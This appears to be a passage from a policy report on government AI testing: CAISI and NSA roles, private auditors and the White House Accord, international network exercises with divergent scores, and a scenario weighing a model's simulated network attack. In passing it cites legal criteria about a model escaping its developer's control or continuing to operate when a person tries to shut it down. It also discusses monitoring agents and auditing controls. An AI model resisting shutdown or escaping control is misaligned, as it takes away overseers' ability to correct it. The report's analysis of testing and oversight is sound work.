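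The United States already has CAISI for civilian testing and the NSA for classified testing, but has not clearly divided the work between them. If both test a model's cyber ability and get different results, officials need to know whether the tasks or the set-ups caused the difference. The two bodies could find out by first running the same unclassified tasks. If their scores matched on those, any later difference would probably come from the classified tasks.

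Better technology might reduce the need for duplicate testing. In March 2026, CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, as Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Such methods might eventually let an agency test a model with secret questions on the developer's own computers.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a different check on the NSA. The Defense Department would designate some federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess frontier models. Universities and non-profits run these long-standing centres for the government. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision, as they do when FedRAMP approves a cloud service. NIST would also publish the missing criteria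 for "trusted partners".

These centres have secure buildings, experienced staff and existing defence contracts, so the Federation considers the extra cost manageable. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a centre that found a mistake in the NSA's test would be criticising an agency of the department that pays it. Congress could reduce the pressure to stay quiet by setting the centres' funding for several years and having them report to someone outside the department as well.

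### Private auditors and the White House Accord

Private auditors could relieve the shortage of government testers. California has a registry for AI auditors, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Buyers can use a registry to find auditors, but it works as a licence only if the state checks applicants' competence and can remove those who do poor work. Annual audits are also infrequent compared with model releases. Anthropic released Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 within about five months in 2026, so an annual auditor would mostly have to judge how a company tests its models, not each model before launch.

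In Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to help define what a competent auditor must be able to do. The UK Accreditation Service would then certify firms that met the requirements, and government departments could choose from those firms. This would use UK AISI's expertise without requiring it to examine every product. However, the role would go beyond the institute's present remit, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff.

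The White House Accord of September 2026 relies on companies to arrange their own checks. The signatories commit to four layers of control, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Companies monitor their models during training and use, and an internal team makes sure the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and an independent committee of each company's board receives the reports.

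At their meeting with officials on 3 December, the six signatories also agreed to announce by the end of the year how they will put their controls in place. They "will aim to" have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The companies are to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so an auditor may have to start work before it knows what it will check. The oversight committee will consist of the company's own directors, who may be independent of the managers but have a duty to the company, and the public does not choose them. The Accord acknowledges that turning these steps into law may eventually make sense.

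An audit of controls is also narrower than a capability evaluation. An auditor could confirm that a company monitors its agents every day and responds to every alert, without finding out whether the model could break into a hospital's network. Confirming that the monitoring happens is still useful, since in July UK AISI was not monitoring its own agents as they worked, but the hospital could not learn from the audit how urgently it needs to repair its network.

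The larger weakness is that the company chooses its auditor. Suppose three auditors would each catch a dangerous model 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. One auditor chosen at random would pass the model 20% of the time. A company that consulted all three and published only the most favourable report would get a pass 49% of the time. A state could prevent this by assigning the auditor, or by requiring companies to file every report they commission.

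Government testing would therefore still have a purpose after companies hired their own examiners, which answers the question Logan Koepke of Upturn raised. Besides having classified knowledge, a state institute can test models whose developers would never hire an auditor that Americans trust, including Chinese models with published weights. It can compare companies using the same tasks, which an auditor with one client cannot do. It can also test the auditors, for example by giving them a model with a hidden fault and recording which of them find it. CAISI could do much of this on a small budget if private firms took over routine audits, but its staff would need to keep running full evaluations themselves to remain good judges of other people's evaluations.

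### Whether different countries get the same result

Governments have had a network for comparing their methods since November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

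For the first joint test, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that the model scored 96.4%, 94.8% and 89.9%, respectively, on school mathematics. The teams then shared their code and records, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to extract the final answer. After the corrections, the model's score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%.

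The institutes' results on a reading test differed even more. The model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. The Americans had put more work into their instructions to the model and asked it to reason before answering. The British and American margins of error were only 0.4 and 0.3 points, because they covered chance variation but not the choice of instructions. Under a treaty with a threshold of 80, the United States would have reported a violation, while Britain and Singapore would have cleared the model.

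These differences arose between friendly governments whose experts met every week and had nothing to hide about the model. Rivals would find it harder to share code and would have more reason to suspect each other's choices. Still, the mathematics test shows that testers can explain a disagreement if they are willing to look at each other's work.

The second exercise, published in 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

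For the third exercise, in July 2025, one group tested AI agents on cyber tasks. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office began with the same settings, with 10 attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and then each changed different settings. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the results for two open models on 119 tasks. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Changing the prompts or removing one tool made no significant difference to overall success, and more randomness in the answers hurt one model but not the other.

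That is encouraging for countries that want comparable results, but the findings may not last. Doubling the token limit hardly helped the model tested with it on the harder benchmark, but UK AISI later found that newer models benefited from much higher limits. A shared set-up can also introduce the same error into every country's results. An automated review of one benchmark found failed attempts to reach the internet in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks. If the simulation caused some of those failures, three institutes could agree on a score that was too low.

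The network's first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), deals with part of this problem. It recommends that evaluators always score answers the same way, but allows them to use different prompts when they want to find the most each model can do. It leaves out safeguard tests, agents, studies of people using AI and the interpretation of results. Governments most need agreement in those areas, and the network plans to work on agents next.

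Joint tests have also given some members much more control than others. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found that the institutes that led each of the three exercises also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but there is no record that it ran a model in any of them. There is no record that Canada did either, so national wealth does not fully explain the difference. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, though the testers used code that CAISI had written.

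A country that only writes questions or checks translations has to trust another country's scores, though it may be best placed to notice mistakes in them. In the third exercise, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the testing.

A shared international body with its own staff and computers could go further. If each of the network's 10 members fully evaluated the same model, they would spend 590 person-weeks in total, while a common team could do the work in 59. Smaller countries would gain the most. But the savings would be largest for unreleased American models, which the US government wants its own agencies to see first.

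Open models are a more realistic place to start, because no government or company has to give permission to test them. Members could each test the same open model twice a year and submit their results before seeing anyone else's. Medical laboratories check one another in a similar way, by analysing identical samples. After a few rounds, each government would know how far its institute's scores usually differed from the others', and could allow for that difference when a result was close to a threshold.

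## Which parts of a testing institute every plan could use

Whether government testing is common ground depends on which parts of it people mean. Every testing body will need staff, tests and models to run them on, however a government divides the work. Rival plans could share these even if they disagree about what to do with the results. But an institute can also have the power to block releases, which supporters of a halt want and supporters of diffusion oppose.

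### What each plan wants built

Skilled staff are the least controversial part. NIST (2025) describes CAISI as "a startup within government" that is looking for software engineers, AI researchers, experts in cyber and biosecurity, and people who can measure how AI systems perform in real settings. Supporters of diffusion have most use for the last group, while security agencies have most use for the biosecurity experts. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, also ask governments to recruit people for threat evaluation.

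Every plan also needs tests that models have not seen. Scale AI, a data company, worked with CAISI on DualChem, 600 questions about chemical processes that could produce either useful or harmful materials. Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, argues in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that governments need their own tests because models learn widely shared ones.

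Secure computers keep test questions secret. Intelligence agencies want this secrecy so that nobody learns which weapons they are worried about. Buyers want to be sure that a model did not learn the answers in training, and ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) gives this reason for the hidden data on NIST's AITE platform.

No plan opposes voluntary access to models before release, but the plans disagree about a legal right to it. In November 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to the most capable models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could get 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations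 before release, but they could release the model if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer says private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace these reviews.

The power to block models is even more divisive. ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) asks for a permanent American agency, outside the Commerce Department, that could enforce safety standards. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would instead let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want a similar power, in a bill that would also override state AI laws.

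Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a narrower power that Anthropic has drafted. Only the Commerce Department could use it, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The danger would have to be foreseeable, imminent, and severe enough to cause over $1 billion of damage or kill or badly injure more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

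Most plans could accept publishing results and working with foreign institutes, but on different terms. MIRI's draft treaty would let the head of its testing body publish detailed results if this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. NIST says CAISI takes part in the network of national institutes partly to "counter authoritarian influence". That aim would make it awkward to work with Chinese testers, as a halt would require. Developers seem comfortable with foreign testers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thinks Britain is well placed to help lead work on safety guidelines, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

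Some critics outside the five plans object to links with intelligence agencies. In the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center argues that treating model safety as a national security matter brings secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

In the table, "accept" means a plan's supporters would agree to a part on conditions, or have not asked for it but could use it. "Divided" means they have taken both sides. Several of the "accept" marks are inferences from what a plan would need.

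| Part | Halt | Race | Diffusion | Roadmaps | Developers | Basis for the contested marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | Want | Want | Want | Want | Want | None contested |
| Test suites | Want | Want | Want | Want | Want | None contested |
| Secure computing | Want | Want | Accept | Accept | Want | None contested |
| Voluntary access before release | Want | Want | Accept | Want | Want | None contested |
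| Legal right to access | Want | Divided | Divided | Want | Accept | Race: MeriTalk on the voluntary June order and the compulsory Gottheimer bill. Diffusion: Kapoor and Narayanan prefer voluntary tests, while the British parliament's business committee wants statutory access |
| Publication | Accept | Divided | Want | Want | Accept | Race: Hindustan Times on the White House's halt to CAISI's reports, and Senator Budd's letter asking for them back |
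| Power to block | Want | Divided | Oppose | Divided | Accept | Race: the June order rules out licensing, but 10 days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline, according to five senators. Diffusion: Narayanan and Kapoor. Roadmaps: Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want licensing, while Chan and colleagues do not recommend it. Developers: Baker Botts |
| Links to intelligence agencies | Accept | Want | Accept | Accept | Want | None contested between the plans |
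| Links to foreign institutes | Want | Accept | Accept | Want | Accept | Race: NIST on CAISI's aims, and The Indian Express on the White House's request that British testers wait |

### The argument for building the shared parts now

A government could build the first four parts without settling any of the disputes in the last column. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Every plan needs to know what models can do.
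2. The same measurements serve all the plans.
3. Building the capacity commits nobody to a plan.
4. The capacity is cheap compared with the cost of ignorance.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in 2023 that governments could make effective policy only if they understood AI better. But some plans need this knowledge much less than others. Governments could enforce the computing cap in MIRI's draft treaty for a while without testing any models. Supporters of diffusion care more about how a model performs in a benefits office than about the most help it could give a hacker. A safer claim is that every plan includes at least one decision that a test result could change. That decision might be how far to lower the cap under a halt, or which defences to repair first under diffusion.

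DualChem shows that rival plans can share test data while disagreeing about which scores are good. Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models. They were right about half the time on dual-use questions, and the best models about 67% of the time. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. An official assessing threats would look at the accuracy, and an authority deciding on a release would worry about how often the models answered. A drug company might welcome those answers, because refusals would hold up its chemists.

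The plans cannot always share a test set-up, because a treaty, a threat assessment and a hospital each need a different token budget or version of the model. An institute that made 10 attempts under each of these three sets of conditions would need 30 runs instead of 10. But it would have to write the task and build the simulated network only once, and much of the skilled work goes into those two steps.

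Hiring staff and buying computers doesn't commit a government to any one plan, but a law that creates an agency sometimes does. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring, so founding the agency would help to end the pause. The supporter of prohibition who proposed UK AISI as a regulator in LabourList hopes instead that existing expertise will make a ban easier to enforce. An institute can make it easier to lift a pause or to impose a ban, so people who fear one of those decisions have some reason to be wary, though each decision would still need its own law.

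CAISI costs $10 million a year, less than 0.5% of the $2.68 billion that Senate appropriators propose for the cyber agency CISA in 2027. If testing lowered the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyber-attack (the figure in Anthropic's draft bill) by one percentage point, it would prevent $10 million of expected damage a year, enough to cover CAISI's budget. An institute with eight times the budget, like Britain's, would have to lower the chance by eight points. Nobody knows whether testing achieves either reduction, and Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading developers recently disclosed had caused damage on the scale of $1 billion.

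CAISI's budget also leaves out what testing costs others. In the earlier example of a release gate, delaying one harmless model by five weeks cost $250 million in lost sales, or 25 times CAISI's annual budget. A testing institute is therefore cheap if it only measures models, but may not be if it also blocks their release.

### Objections from each side

Supporters of a halt can object that a testing institute makes continued development look responsible. A series of reassuring reports could persuade ministers to wait until developers have trained a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues argue, in response to people who would rather pause later, that a halt would then require more invasive measures.

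But ministers were already waiting to act before anyone tested models for them. While there is no political will to halt AI development, it would continue if the institutes closed, and there would be less evidence about it. An institute can also lower the risk of false reassurance by never describing a model as safe.

Critics of regulation fear that testers will become licensers. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment and hinder innovation, whoever oversees it, according to Hindustan Times. The fear is reasonable, since ControlAI wants to turn both the British and the American institutes into regulators. However, a government can block models without a testing institute. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, and could have done so even if CAISI had never existed. Without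 testers, officials would use such powers based on worse evidence.

Supporters of a race worry that testing will help China by delaying American models or revealing what they can do. Scher and colleagues admit that their own plan would give up the American lead. They estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. A 60-day review, the longest under the American AI Security Act, would use up about a third of that time if all work stopped during it. But the developer could keep training its next model, so it would mainly lose sales.

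Leaks are harder to prevent. A domestic institute can reduce the danger by testing on the developer's computers and taking away only the results. A rival would still learn from the results alone that something is possible. This is a reason to delay publishing some findings, but not to avoid running the tests.

Voluntary testing has some effect, because developers have repaired faults that UK AISI found. Other critics still say that testing changes nothing if the tester has no power over developers. The guest commentary from RUSI objects that UK AISI evaluates models only on a voluntary basis, and calls for Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home before building a coalition to ban it everywhere. Someone who takes that view would not accept any test as a substitute for a prohibition.

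A tester can also report to someone with the power to act. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed private verifiers. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who could then issue an emergency order (Rep. Trahan's office, *Frontier Act section by section*, 2026). A state institute could have the same duty. That would partly answer the charge that testers are powerless, but it would strengthen Sacks' objection, because developers would then treat the testers much like a licensing authority.

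### One result and five responses

Suppose a government institute tests whether an unreleased model can attack a simulated company network like "The Last Ones", with no security staff defending it. With its safeguards switched off, the model completes the whole attack in six of ten runs. The developer plans to launch the model in three weeks.

The next day, halt supporters would call for a shutdown. British MPs have already proposed a power to order one. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes their amendment of March 2026, headed "Last-resort powers in respect of data centres and AI models". In the United States, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation, accelerate AI research, and keep operating when a person tries to shut it down. The test provides evidence only about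 the first of these, so halt supporters would need tests of the other two. They would also want to know how much computing power the developer used to train the model. If it was less than a proposed treaty's cap, the cap would be too high.

Officials who want to win a race would spend the three weeks repairing government networks and checking that nobody could steal the model's weights. They would ask the NSA whether the model counted as covered under the June order. They would also need the best Chinese models' results on the same network, because holding back the American model would protect very little if criminals could already download a Chinese one that succeeded half the time.

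Under the licensing that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues propose, the authority would stop the launch until the developer had adequate protections, so it would need to test the version customers would use. If an expert could get past that version's safeguards in 10 minutes, criminals would soon have most of the ability the testers saw. If that took the expert weeks, the developer would have the beginnings of a safety case.

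Diffusion supporters would let the launch go ahead and warn hospitals and utilities the same day. They would need to know whether ordinary monitoring stops the attack and how long repairs take. They would also ask for money. The Senate's proposal for CISA includes a cybersecurity adviser for every state and at least $5 million for AI-assisted security testing and similar checks at civilian agencies, according to MeriTalk. This is the right kind of help, but it would not protect many hospitals in three weeks. Scher and colleagues think defenders might eventually secure all critical systems, but expect attackers to have the advantage for a period before then.

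The developer would strengthen the model's safeguards, perhaps limit access to customers it had checked, and prepare for court. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would have to convince a judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose the average break-in does $5 million of damage, so attackers need 200 successes to reach $1 billion. The government's lawyers would rely on the test's 60% success rate, at which attackers would need about 333 attempts. At $85 a run, the price UK AISI reported for one leading model, the computing would cost about $28,000. The developer's lawyers would rely on an estimate that safeguards and security staff would cut the success rate to 1%. Attackers would then need 20,000 attempts and $1.7 million of computing, and any of the failures could give them away.

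The judge, the release authority and the hospitals would all benefit from one more test, in which the customer version attacks a network with security staff on duty. By the 3/n rule, the testers would need about 300 failures in a row to show that the model succeeds less than 1% of the time. If each run took a security team a day, one team would need more than a year. In the three weeks before launch it could complete 15 runs, and even if the model failed in all of them, its true success rate could be as high as 18%.
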